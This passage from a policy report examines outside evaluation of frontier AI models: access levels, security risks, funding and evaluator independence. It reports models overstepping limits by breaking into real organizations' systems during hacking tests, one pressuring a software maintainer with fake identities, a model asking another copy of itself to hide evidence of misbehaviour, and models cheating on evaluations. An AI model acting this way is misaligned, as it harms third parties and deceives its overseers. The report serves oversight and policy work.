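However, 20 days of testing need not delay a release by 20 days, because an evaluation causes delay only if it lasts longer than the company's own final checks. SecureBio's access to GPT-5.5 ended on 9 April 2026, and OpenAI published its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) on 23 April. If SecureBio had kept its access until the day before publication, it would have had 15 weekdays instead of 6, with no change to the launch date. To influence the release, it would have needed to report somewhat earlier, so that OpenAI had time to respond. Still, starting a week earlier and ending a few days before launch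 would have given SecureBio close to 20 days.

The other argument is that the model may change during those four weeks, making the results out of date. Safeguards can change too. OpenAI said it had fixed a problem with GPT-5.5's safeguards, and that in its own red-teaming the final configuration blocked all verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks. But Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that UK AISI could not properly test that configuration. Readers therefore had to rely on OpenAI's own claim that the fix worked.

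Models change before release, which is a reason to spend most of the testing time on an early version and the last few days on the final one. Work on an early version can expose faults in the tests. METR read failed runs by an early checkpoint of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and found seven faulty tasks. When it left those tasks out, the final model's estimated time horizon rose from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. An evaluator who had already found and repaired such faults could spend the last days running the tests. This arrangement fails if the developer changes the model substantially in the final week, but then the developer's own earlier tests are also out of date.

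### Three access levels

Charnock and colleagues' three access levels build on one another. AL2 includes everything in AL1, and AL3 includes everything in both.

| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Black-box access with checkpoints, a helpful-only version, chain of thought and the option to switch classifiers off | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's data, log-probabilities, control of sampling, classifier responses | Activations, gradients, full control of fine-tuning, direct access to classifiers |
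| Training data | Excluded sources, hazardous topics included, areas of safety training | Nothing | Detailed contents and how the developer selected them |
| Deployment settings | System prompt, tools and permissions | Non-public tool configurations, sampling settings | Design of the scaffolding |
| Internal evaluation results | Statements about results | Detailed methods | Full reports and transcripts |
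| Safety measures | List of measures, design and accuracy of filters | Nothing | Filter thresholds, safety datasets, rules for staff access |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Suggested use | Minor updates and low-risk models | Significant jumps in capability | Step changes, or releases that depend on the result |

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol is a useful recent test of the scheme. OpenAI gave METR the final checkpoint, a helpful-only version and the raw chain of thought, which is most of AL1's model access. METR doesn't mention getting earlier checkpoints or having classifiers switched off, though SecureBio had several checkpoints of the same model. METR doesn't mention fine-tuning or log-probabilities either, so nothing in its report suggests it had AL2 access.

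METR received a guide to setting up Codex, benchmark scores and updated answers to a questionnaire about risk. OpenAI also told it about incidents during internal use, including attempts by the model to have another copy of itself conceal evidence of misbehaviour. This went beyond AL1, which requires only a list of the types of incident that the company tracks. But METR didn't report whether it received the system prompt, details of the training data or the accuracy of the filters.

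For Sol, OpenAI therefore came close to AL1 on model access and partly met it on information, but METR's report doesn't state how long the evaluation lasted. The public evidence doesn't show that OpenAI reached even AL1. The nine weekdays for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max fell well short of AL1, so OpenAI didn't reach that level whatever else it provided. Charnock and colleagues accept that a company may choose different levels for different parts of access. Rating each part separately would be more informative than giving an overall level, which a single missing item can lower.

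Charnock and colleagues acknowledge two limits to their scheme. They relied on public information, so companies may already give evaluators more than the levels assume. They also matched the levels to the EU Code's term "appropriate", which is open to interpretation. The Code's glossary, published by the European Commission (2025), defines it as "suitable and necessary" for assessing or reducing the risk, whether through best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues match these three standards to AL1, AL2 and AL3, and treat AL1 as the minimum.

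Several parts of the Code make this reading doubtful. Its opening principles say that appropriate measures will often require at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. For a major new model, that would make AL2 the usual minimum. The Code also lists activations and gradients among what evaluators should get "as appropriate", while Charnock and colleagues reserve full access to them for AL3. They also describe AL1 as "minimal information", although it includes filter details that they elsewhere class as substantial.

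The glossary also defines best practice as what providers accept as the best way to assess risk. A company could therefore argue that access other companies refuse is not yet best practice, and every refusal would strengthen that argument. An evaluator could reply that the access must still be suitable and necessary for finding the risk, no matter how few companies grant it.

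## Keeping outside access secure

Companies often cite security as a reason to limit what evaluators can see and do. This concern is reasonable because some of the access that makes a test informative would also help a thief or an attacker. But the most serious harm publicly linked to outside testing in 2026 came from the models themselves, which broke into real organizations' systems during hacking tests.

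### What can go wrong

Someone who copies a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards, and the developer can't get the copy back. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) gives Meta's LLaMA as an example. Meta distributed the model to approved outside researchers in February 2023, and the full model, including its weights, then appeared on BitTorrent, a public file-sharing network. Most evaluators of closed models couldn't cause such a leak, because they send questions to a model on the developer's servers and never hold its weights.

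Trade secrets can leak even if the model's weights don't. An evaluator who learns how a company trains its models could help a competitor build a similar one. Charnock and colleagues point out that this can happen by accident when the same evaluator works for several companies. Competitors can also copy a model without an evaluator's help. In 2025 OpenAI said the Chinese company DeepSeek might have trained its own models on answers it collected from OpenAI's models through automated queries. Collecting answers this way requires only a customer's access, so keeping evaluators out would do little to prevent it.

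Criminals could try to break into an evaluator's account to get its list of jailbreaks or use its helpful-only model. In April 2026, members of a private online forum gained access to Claude Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced its limited release. They reportedly used the credentials of a member employed by a contractor that does evaluation work for Anthropic (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the group guessed the model's location from leaked information about Anthropic's past practices. The group reportedly didn't use the model for cyberattacks, and Anthropic said it had no indication that the activity went beyond the contractor.

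Finally, a test can do harm even if everyone involved is honest. To measure hacking ability, evaluators switch off a model's safeguards and tell it to break into a simulated network. If the model can also reach the internet, it may attack a real network.

### The Access–Risk Matrix

Hurel and colleagues' paper for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, centres on the Access–Risk Matrix. The matrix rates how much each kind of access helps with each kind of harm. The rows list eight types of access, from querying a model to using the computers it runs on. The columns list seven security risks and one outcome, weaponization, in which someone uses the model to do real damage. A rating is high if the attack would be much harder without that access, medium if the access helps noticeably, and low if it contributes only indirectly.

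The table gives the ratings for three of the eight types of access.

| Risk | Querying the model | Reading its internals | Changing its internals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of the model | Medium | High | Medium |
| Learning enough to build a similar model | Low | Medium | Not rated |
| Tampering with the model | Not rated | Not rated | High |
| Getting past its safeguards | High | Medium | High |
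| Weaponization | Medium | Medium | High |
| Accidental exposure of information | Low | High | Medium |
| Stolen credentials | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Access that outlasts the project | Medium | Not rated | High |

Hurel and colleagues consider changing a model's internals, which includes fine-tuning, the riskiest type of access, with four high risk ratings. An evaluator who can retrain the model could plant a backdoor or remove its refusals, and someone could then use the altered model for an attack. If the evaluator's access stays open after the project ends, the tampering could continue. The risk of theft is medium for this type of access but high for reading the internals, because whoever can read the weights may be able to copy them.

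These ratings matter because experiments with smaller models suggest fine-tuning is the most useful addition to black-box access. However, fine-tuning shares a row in the matrix with direct editing of the weights and safety controls. Hurel and colleagues describe tampering as a change that affects every later user of the model. An evaluator who fine-tunes a separate copy on the developer's servers can't affect other users, and the developer can delete the copy when the test ends. That would greatly reduce the risks of tampering and lingering access, though the evaluator could still misuse the copy during the test. Developers therefore shouldn't treat the high ratings as a reason to refuse fine-tuning altogether.

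The matrix is based on expert judgement. Hurel and colleagues held three workshops between October and December 2025 and consulted 39 experts in all, including people from AI companies, evaluators and cybersecurity firms. They call the ratings "indicative" and say some of the threats are hypothetical. Most of their real-world examples come from settings other than model evaluation, because companies disclose few incidents. A high rating means that the access would help with an attack, not that the attack is likely. Google funded the project, but the paper's recommendations don't obviously favour developers.

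The matrix also largely did not cover what went wrong a few months later. Hurel and colleagues left out government testers and most cases where a model misbehaves without a human attacker. One row of the matrix covers the tools and network connections that evaluators give a model. It has ratings for getting past safeguards and for lingering access, but none for weaponization or accidental exposure. Even a rating for accidental exposure would have covered only leaked information and would not have applied to a model that attacks a stranger's computer.

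The first recommendation in RUSI's summary of the paper is that companies not let security concerns hinder safety-critical tests. The paper recommends that developers, evaluators and policymakers agree on names for levels of access, share security practices, and use incident reports to revise the matrix. Agreeing on names may be harder than it sounds, since the paper adopts AL1 to AL3 from Charnock and colleagues but places the raw chain of thought and system prompts in AL2, while the original scheme includes both in AL1.

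### Protections and their gaps

Most outside evaluators reach a model through a controlled interface. They send requests to the developer's servers, which run the model and return the results, so the weights never leave. The interface can also offer fine-tuning or selected information about the model's internals. It doesn't stop an evaluator from misusing the answers or make a helpful-only model any less helpful. The developer can also see the evaluator's questions and could later train on them. Developers routinely use the basic version for frontier models, but interfaces that give outsiders a full set of white-box tools are still mostly a proposal.

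A secure enclave is a sealed part of a computer whose hardware hides the data inside it even from the machine's operator. In principle, a developer could put its model in one and an evaluator could add a private test, without either seeing the other's material. But Charnock and colleagues say such tools need to handle large computations more efficiently, and current enclaves require everyone involved to be online at once. An enclave also can't control what people do with the results, and hardware flaws might still leak information. Enclaves don't yet appear to be a regular part of frontier model testing.

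On-site work relies on simpler measures. The evaluator reads documents in a supervised room or uses the company's own machines, perhaps with an escort and without a wireless connection. Charnock and colleagues propose such measures for AI, noting that other industries routinely use them. These measures make files harder to copy but can't stop a visitor from remembering what they read. Working on site may also make it harder for evaluators to use their own tools or keep their methods from the company.

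Least-privilege accounts give each evaluator only the access the test needs, and they can expire automatically. Developers already put time limits on access, but outsiders know little about how narrow the permissions are. The Mythos Preview case shows why narrow permissions matter. A security key can stop someone who has stolen a password, but it won't help much if the account holder is willing to share access. Narrow permissions would at least limit what the person given that access could reach.

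Developers and evaluators already keep logs of tests. A log can show who did what, but it prevents harm only if someone reads it in time. For example, Anthropic had records of a January 2026 break-in that it didn't identify until August.

Vetting and confidentiality agreements address risks that technical controls can't. OpenAI checks the identity of security researchers before giving them more permissive models through its Trusted Access for Cyber scheme, though Hurel and colleagues point out that this is limited to cybersecurity. OpenAI's evaluation contracts also include confidentiality terms. Vetting can miss a dishonest person and doesn't prevent mistakes. A contract lets a company sue after a leak but can't undo it.

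All of these protections take staff time, and Charnock and colleagues warn that developers may not have enough people with the right experience. Hurel and colleagues assign every technical control to developers, and assign contracts and most procedures to developers and evaluators jointly. They assign no protection to evaluators alone. This division makes sense when the model and the test both run on the developer's servers, but many hacking tests run in environments that the evaluator builds.

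### Tests that reached real systems

In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic searched its own records for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of 141,006 test runs, Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three real organizations. The security firm Irregular had built and operated the test environments, while Anthropic supplied the models and a prompt stating that they had no internet access. The models did have access, because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

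In the most serious case, a model obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data. In another, a model published malicious software that ran on 15 outside systems. Two of the organizations hadn't noticed anything before Anthropic contacted them. A later Anthropic assessment reported a fourth incident, from January, that the original search had missed. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

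Irregular was responsible for setting up the environment correctly, and Anthropic for making sure its model was safe to run there. Anthropic acknowledged that both companies could have checked the internet connections before the tests and monitored the runs more closely. It said it was approaching the fixes as if it alone were responsible. That is sensible, since Anthropic had chosen to run the models without their usual cyber safeguards.

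Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reported that models from Meta and OpenAI, like Anthropic's, had compromised outside organizations during Irregular's tests. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the customers' disclosures to the same issue. Irregular says it had given a fictional target company a name that happened to match a real website. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* calls this a problem in the evaluation supply chain, which is a fair description because one contractor's mistake can affect every developer that uses it.

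Irregular says the incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Anthropic's original count works out to about 1 in 23,500. At that rate, if the runs were independent, a round of 5,000 would have about a 19% chance of at least one incident, and ten such rounds about an 88% chance. The runs weren't independent, since four of the six attacked the same target. The estimate still shows why a rare failure becomes likely when evaluators run tests thousands of times.

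UK AISI's incident was different because the institute had given the models internet access on purpose. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), it ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models, with the developers' cyber classifiers off. In 10 runs, models took a total of 19 unauthorized actions directed at real people or organizations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure a maintainer, who refused. UK AISI found no evidence of resulting real-world harm, but said harm was sometimes narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on people being alert.

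UK AISI ran this test and was responsible for containing it. Its security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and contained it within about an hour. The team relied on general network monitoring because the institute had no system for monitoring the test as it ran. UK AISI had earlier judged open internet access an acceptable risk, and admitted that it hadn't reconsidered that judgement quickly enough as models improved. Some of the prompts were also misconfigured, which led the model to treat the task as impossible within the rules, which it wasn't.

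Poor containment only partly explains these incidents. Anthropic at first described its own cases as closer to operational failures than alignment failures. After further experiments, it concluded that the models had dismissed evidence that their targets were real and had been willing to cause harm to finish a task. In a simulation of one incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models behaved similarly about 30% of the time. One of Anthropic's new monitors, which reads a model's reasoning after a run, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. But Anthropic's new live monitors reliably caught such behaviour in its tests.

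### The halt in testing and the new rules

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day it began its review. It restarted internal ones fairly soon, but Reuters reported that external evaluations of unreleased models stayed on hold for "several weeks". Anthropic announced on 31 August that the external evaluations had resumed. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that the company had also paused some higher-risk training. The halt was justified, but it shows how easily a developer can suspend outside testing that depends on voluntary access.

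Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets conditions for every organization that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. Read literally, this includes government institutes. Tests should normally run without internet access, and testers should check the isolation before each evaluation and confirm that the model can solve the task within the rules. Testers must state in the prompt what the model may and may not do, monitor each run live, and stop the run if the model goes beyond its instructions. Anthropic says it follows the same practices, and admits that its earlier security work had overlooked evaluations, especially those by third parties.

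These conditions could make tests less realistic. Irregular argues that real attackers use the internet, so a model tested without it may look less dangerous than it is. A person familiar with the matter told Semafor that Irregular had nevertheless cut off internet access until it had a new containment process. Anthropic would allow exceptions if it and the tester can reliably detect and stop a model that goes out of bounds. Allowing exceptions is better than a permanent ban, but it takes more preparation, and Irregular usually has only 48 to 72 hours to complete an evaluation. Developers that want safer tests will probably have to allow more time for them.

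In October 2026, NIST, the NSA and CISA issued ten voluntary practices for handling incidents with AI agents during training and evaluation. According to ExecutiveGov, they cover preparing for incidents, detecting them, responding, recovering and reporting. They include shutting down unwanted behaviour, confirming containment before agents resume work, and notifying the government. The guidance adapts NIST's existing advice on cybersecurity incidents and draws on CAISSI's experience of testing frontier models. Slides by Raunak and Cihon (2026) show that NIST was already working on AI incident response in May, before the summer's disclosures.

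Anthropic's conditions are mainly meant to prevent an incident, while much of the federal guidance covers how to respond once one has started. The guidance would have been useful in July, when Anthropic, Irregular and UK AISI were all investigating incidents within days of one another. But it is voluntary and written for frontier developers, so it may not settle what a developer and its contractor owe each other.

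### Whether government testers have the better record

UK AISI detected its incident in three days, while the earliest incident in Irregular's environments went unnoticed for about seven months. UK AISI published its findings a week after discovering the problem. However, it had deliberately left internet access open, and its test began on 25 July, four days after OpenAI had publicly warned that models could attack real systems during evaluations. Anthropic had stopped its own cyber evaluations by then but hadn't yet said so publicly, and UK AISI's account doesn't mention a private warning.

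The incident rates don't settle the question either. Models acted outside the rules in 8% of UK AISI's runs and in a tiny fraction of Irregular's, but the two used different tasks, models and internet settings. One institute and one contractor are also too few to generalize about government and private testers. CAISI has reported no similar incident, but it had stopped publishing its model reviews. METR and Apollo Research mostly run other kinds of tests.

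The record therefore doesn't show that either developers or outside evaluators are safer, since OpenAI's break-in to Hugging Face began in an internal evaluation. These incidents also don't show who would best protect a model's weights, because none of them involved an evaluator holding the weights.

Developers and evaluators could at least agree before each test who will check the isolation and who can stop a run. When the model runs on the developer's servers, the developer is well placed to stop a run because it can see what the model is doing and cut it off. But a developer that watches every run also sees the evaluator's methods, and it may not be allowed to watch a classified test. Government testers would then have to monitor the test themselves.

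## Who counts as a qualified and independent evaluator

A developer that hands over a helpful-only model has to trust the people who test it, and the public has to trust what they report. Almost anyone can claim to be an independent evaluator, though some state laws and bills would license or register such organizations. Evaluators have published guidance that is mostly about independence, while the guidance from OpenAI and a network of government institutes is almost entirely about method.

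### The evaluators' own standard

The AI Evaluator Forum is a network of independent evaluation organizations that work "in the public interest", according to *AI Evaluator Forum*, the launch announcement from Transluce, a nonprofit research lab in San Francisco. The Forum's standard, AEF-1 (Stosz, Elmgren and colleagues, December 2025), covers independence, access and transparency. Its subtitle is *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, so it sets minimum requirements rather than describing ideal practice. On independence, it includes a recusal rule for people who hold equity, as *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) notes. On access, it suggests giving evaluators 20 business days, which they have rarely had.

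In September 2026, more than 100 researchers and heads of organizations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter that cites AEF-1 as an example of the terms they want. The letter is about evaluators who work inside AI companies, but most of its conditions make just as much sense for ordinary pre-release tests.

On independence, the signatories say frontier companies should not own or govern an evaluator or have other significant business with it. A large consulting firm such as Accenture may find that harder to satisfy than a small nonprofit. A company may pay an evaluator for the test itself, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the findings. Evaluators should also disclose and reduce any conflicts of interest.

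On transparency, evaluators should keep full editorial control. A company could ask for redactions only to protect things like intellectual property, privacy and public safety, and only for a limited time. These limits conflict with the veto in OpenAI's published contract terms and with part of Anthropic's practice. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three tiers of outside evaluators at Anthropic. Only those in the lowest tier, which includes SecureBio, need the company's permission to publish. SecureBio says it follows principles that expand on AEF-1 in every assessment, but only the developer can give up its veto over publication.

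Developers control evaluators' access and time, so evaluators often have to choose between refusing a test and running it on worse terms than they wanted. If they go ahead, the signatories want them to disclose what access they had and the broader terms of the evaluation. This is a sensible fallback because readers can then discount results obtained on poor terms. METR, for example, published the dates of its access to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. But a non-disclosure agreement that covers the terms of the test may prevent an evaluator from disclosing a bad condition, which is one reason the Forum wants those agreements narrowed.

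To support its claim that AEF-1 has seen early adoption, the letter links to Transluce, METR and SecureBio. Each employs at least one of the people who wrote the standard, so their adoption shows that those people are willing to follow their own rules. It would be stronger evidence of adoption if a developer wrote AEF-1's terms into its contracts.

Rules about shareholdings and payment also leave out part of what makes an evaluator independent. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) argues that independence depends on who controls the computing power, data, funding and model access, and on whether evaluators can publish, repeat and continue their work. Its example is Kenya, which gained access by taking part in an international exercise to test AI agents. The public record doesn't show how long that access lasted or whether Kenya could renew it. A tester in that position may have no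 financial conflict of interest and still be unable to check a surprising result a month later.

### What OpenAI and the government institutes ask for

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends choosing a harness, OpenAI's word for the scaffolding around the model, to suit the claim a test is meant to support. That claim might be about the most a model can do, how it compares with another model, or whether its safeguards hold. To find the most a model can do, evaluators should use the strongest credible harness. To compare two models, they should use the same tasks, scoring, budget, and harness or set of harnesses for both.

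A model's score also depends on how many tokens the evaluator lets it use. When UK AISI raised the limit in its cyber tests from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising. OpenAI concludes that evaluators should report a score that is still rising at the limit as a lower bound.

Evaluators should also check for misleading results. METR first estimated a time horizon of about 13 hours for GPT-5.4, but the figure fell to about 6 hours after human reviewers removed successes the model had achieved by cheating. Apollo Research tested whether GPT-5.5 would underperform if high scores might block its deployment. The model still answered correctly, but 52% of its samples showed moderate or stronger signs that it suspected it was in an alignment test.

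OpenAI asks evaluators of its models' capabilities to run at least a baseline with Codex. Codex should stay a baseline, because when METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it got much better results with its own scaffolding.

A developer that tells its testers how to test could later use the same advice to dismiss results it dislikes. But most of this advice makes a model look more capable, and therefore more dangerous, than a careless test would, so the advice isn't obviously self-serving. The playbook's omissions favour OpenAI more. The playbook has no rules on conflicts of interest or on an evaluator's right to publish, and it makes the reporting of details subject to "any security or confidentiality concerns".

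The government guidance comes from *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (July 2026), a guide for third-party evaluators who run existing tests that software can score. The guide is from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until it changed its focus to the science of measurement.

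One of the Network's main rules is to divide the questions into separate sets. Evaluators try out ideas on two to five questions, improve their prompts on 70–80% of the total, and calculate the reported score from the remaining 20–30%. Otherwise they might choose prompts that happen to suit the scored questions. But scoring fewer questions makes the result less precise. With 200 questions and a model that gets half of them right, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points either way. If the evaluator keeps only 45 questions for the final score, it rises to about 15. The Network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and says the number of questions in each set matters more.

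| | AI Evaluator Forum (letter and AEF-1) | OpenAI's playbook | International Network's guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors | Evaluators and researchers | A developer | Nine countries and the EU |
| Competence | Deep expertise in the risk area | Suitable harness, strong elicitation, checks for misleading results | Valid tests, separate question sets, automatic graders checked against people |
| Conflicts of interest | No company ownership, no other significant business, no pay tied to findings, recusal rule for equity holders | No rules | No rules |
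| Publication rights | Evaluator has editorial control, company can request limited redactions | No rules | No rules |
| Reporting | Methods, findings, access and terms | Claim, tested system, budget, elicitation and validity checks | Settings, safeguards, uncertainty and signs of evaluation awareness |

The Network's guide doesn't cover red-teaming, tests of a model's tendencies, studies of how much a model helps people, or the interpretation of results. For problems specific to testing AI agents, the Network refers readers to other sources. The guide therefore omits much of the work that METR, Apollo Research and Irregular do. A new organization could follow the whole guide and still be unable to judge whether a model can break into a hospital's network. The Network presents the guide as a starting point because automated tests are likely to be among the first that a new evaluator runs.

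None of these documents sets an entry test for evaluators. Developers or governments could create one by checking whether evaluators can find a known hidden behaviour in a model, as the red team did in the sandbagging game. After the summer's break-ins, they should also check whether an evaluator can contain a model and protect its own accounts. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents of its own, including one in March in which attackers stole a key for using public models. It believes the attackers accessed no sensitive information. An organization that discloses such incidents isn't necessarily less secure than one that reports none.

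### Who pays for the tests

Developers already pay for some outside tests. This has advantages because they have the money, they need the results, and testing a model costs little compared with training it. OpenAI pays regardless of the result, which removes the most direct incentive to please the client, but evaluators may still hope for more work. Suppose an evaluator expects four tests a year from one developer at $200,000 each, and a damaging report would cut its chance of keeping this work from 90% to 60%. The report would then cost it $240,000 in expected annual income, more than the fee for one test. This can influence even an honest evaluator's judgment about which doubtful findings are worth another week of arguing with the client.

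The conflict grows if the evaluator sells the developer other services. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* draws a comparison with Enron, whose auditor, Arthur Andersen, also earned large consulting fees from the energy company before it collapsed in 2001. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* argues that evaluators shouldn't sell advice. Even free advice can cause difficulty. METR has advised companies on their safety policies, and an adviser may find it awkward to report later that the policy doesn't work.

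Philanthropic funding avoids the fee but gives donors influence over which risks evaluators study. According to Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026), METR's funders include Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and groups linked to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has put a lot of money into work on risks from advanced AI. Donors worried about human extinction are less likely to pay for tests for other harms, such as unfair credit decisions. Donations can also stop at short notice, and Tech Policy Press calls them unpredictable and too small to support the field.

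It proposes that frontier companies pay into a common AI Assessment Fund, which the Frontier Model Forum would help to start. If the fund chose the evaluators, an evaluator could write a harsh report on a company without losing that company's business. But the companies would still share an interest in easy tests, and the Frontier Model Forum is their industry body. If they could leave the fund or cut their payments at will, the evaluators would depend on several developers instead of one. A compulsory levy and a board the companies don't control would be safer.

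SecureBio belongs to a consortium, led by the nonprofit FAR.AI, that won a three-year European Commission contract to help assess chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. SecureBio will adapt its Virology Capabilities Test for the Commission and write new tests. A contractor paid by a regulator has less reason to please developers, though it may hesitate to criticize the regulator. SecureBio also depends on developers for its pre-release tests, so it has to stay on reasonable terms with both them and the Commission.

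Independence from developers isn't always enough, either. *IBIB* (2026) ranked eleven AI systems, which cost $245.99 in total to run. The authors' employer, Iterate.ai, paid for this, and none of the tested companies gave the authors money, credits or early access. But Iterate.ai sells AI systems itself, and several of the eleven came from its competitors. The authors disclosed this, so readers can allow for it.

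Free access to a model is also a form of compensation. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) asks researchers to report all in-kind support, including model access, and to flag any support from a company whose product they are studying. This rule would work just as well for ordinary model tests.

### Whether third parties have enough capacity

METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised $71 million in six months, Infobae reports. That is nearly five times the roughly $15 million METR had described in its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), where it said that each of its three main lines of work could make excellent use of about $5 million in 2026.

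METR's new money is also about seven times CAISI's annual appropriation, but it is a one-time sum. Spread over three years, it would provide about $24 million a year, still more than twice what Congress gives CAISI. At IFP's estimate of $350,000 per technical employee, that would pay for nearly 70 people, or about 34 if competition with AI companies doubled the cost.

Most public funding figures for other evaluators are for single grants. In October 2024, RAND (2024) announced that it and METR would receive about $38 million from The Audacious Project, a group of philanthropic funders, to develop tests and run them on new models before release. RAND didn't say in the announcement how the two would divide the money. Founders Pledge, which directs donations to charities, lists grants of $500,000 to a FAR.AI team and $200,000 to Apart Research to test whether models manipulate people. At $350,000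 a year per person, the $500,000 grant would employ one specialist for about 17 months.

Third parties are therefore short of specialists in some fields, which is a different shortage from CAISI's. METR could probably afford the basic testing workload estimated earlier, about 17 people, but it specializes in autonomy and loss of control, and its donations don't increase the supply of virologists. SecureBio had to reduce the scope of its test of GPT-6 Astra, and at least three developers have relied on Irregular for hacking tests. In some fields, losing one organization would leave a gap that money couldn't fill for a year or more.

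New kinds of work will also use up staff quickly. Six METR employees now have access to Anthropic's internal systems. If METR assigned six people to each of the six companies that signed September's White House accord on outside checks, it would need 36 people. According to METR's *Updates*, it published reviews of two parts of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report on 20 October and 5 November, two to three months after the report. METR may have had good reasons to take that long, but developers usually launch newer models in that time.

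Universities have less money and less access. *Frontier Lag* (2026) warns that unless research grants explicitly cover the cost of using commercial models, large-scale testing could be left to a few well-funded labs with close ties to industry. The AI Security Institute points to French guidance on what evaluators should do first when time, computing power and expertise are short, which the Network's own guide calls an open question. In 2024, Anthropic offered to pay outsiders to write safety tests and said that demand for good ones was already "outpacing the supply" (Tarantola, *Anthropic aims to fix one of the biggest problems in AI*).

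Third parties have some advantages over government institutes. They aren't bound by civil service pay scales, they can hire without waiting for Congress, and they can expand within months with donors' money. But they recruit from the same small group of specialists, so if METR hires ten people from CAISI, the country has no more testers than before.

### Whether METR is independent enough

METR is a good test of these rules because Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, named it as a suitable organization for outside oversight of AI companies. Its critics mainly worry that it may be too close to the people it is supposed to judge, which is a harder problem than funding. METR says it takes no money from the companies it evaluates or from their employees.

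METR's founder and chief executive, Beth Barnes, worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, and her colleagues include former Anthropic employees. Some of METR's funders belong to the movement that has shaped much of the debate about AI risk. Evaluators and developers may therefore share friends and assumptions, and an evaluator may hope to work at one of the companies later. These ties can do harm even if nobody suppresses a finding, because an evaluator who considers a company's safety staff honest and competent may accept an explanation that a stranger would question.

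The company can also choose its evaluator and decide how long the evaluation continues. METR needs early access to models, and the companies give it large numbers of free tokens. It could pay for tokens with donations, but it can't get an unreleased model elsewhere. A few dozen people also can't check everything that a company with thousands of employees tells them. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, some researchers and evaluators fear that AI companies influence independent reviews too much by restricting publication and access.

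METR's work is good evidence that it can criticize the companies that give it access. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examined Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR wrote that it did "not think the report adequately supports its conclusion". In another review, METR (2026) read the complete version of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 and assessed whether the redactions in the public version were reasonable. Anthropic has since given METR much wider access, so METR doesn't seem to have lost access by criticizing the company.

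This is evidence against capture, but neither review blocked a release or cost Anthropic much money. A finding that threatened an important launch would be a better test, and the public record has no clear example of one. The October 2026 agreement would help in such a case, because Anthropic has given up the right to block METR's publications and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

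Even two evaluators can find a serious fault if they know where to look. In October 2026, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents and had found several new vulnerabilities. But such a small team is less useful for showing that no fault exists, which is what the public usually wants to know.

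Replacing METR with a government institute wouldn't remove the social ties. Paul Christiano, who led ARC when METR was still part of it, later joined CAISI, and UK AISI has also hired from the companies it tests. Most people who know how to test frontier models learned by building them, so a rule against hiring former company staff would leave evaluators with much less expertise. It makes more sense to have several evaluators with different backgrounds test the same model. Waiting periods before evaluators can join a company they have judged would also help. *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*, in Punto Informatico, reports another safeguard in Anthropic's criteria, which rule out evaluators who hold its shares or receive its funding.

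METR itself used to be modest about its role. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* quotes a statement in which METR called its early work on GPT-4 and Claude "informal pilots" and said nobody should regard it as having audited either model. Its top priority was the science of evaluation. That description fit the early tests, but it is harder to maintain now that METR publishes judgements on whether a company's case for safety is sound.

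Some critics object to outside evaluation altogether. *Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad*, an essay by someone worried about human extinction, argues that it has ended up helping AI companies. One reader replied that the essay overstates its case but makes important points, and that an evaluator who honestly reports reassuring facts may still make people less afraid than they ought to be. That could happen, particularly if newspapers turn "we found no evidence of this danger in nine days" into "experts say the model is safe". But this is a better argument for careful wording than for giving up outside evaluation, because without it the public would have only the company's word. METR's review of the Anthropic report gave the public a reason to be less reassured.

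### Testing without an invitation

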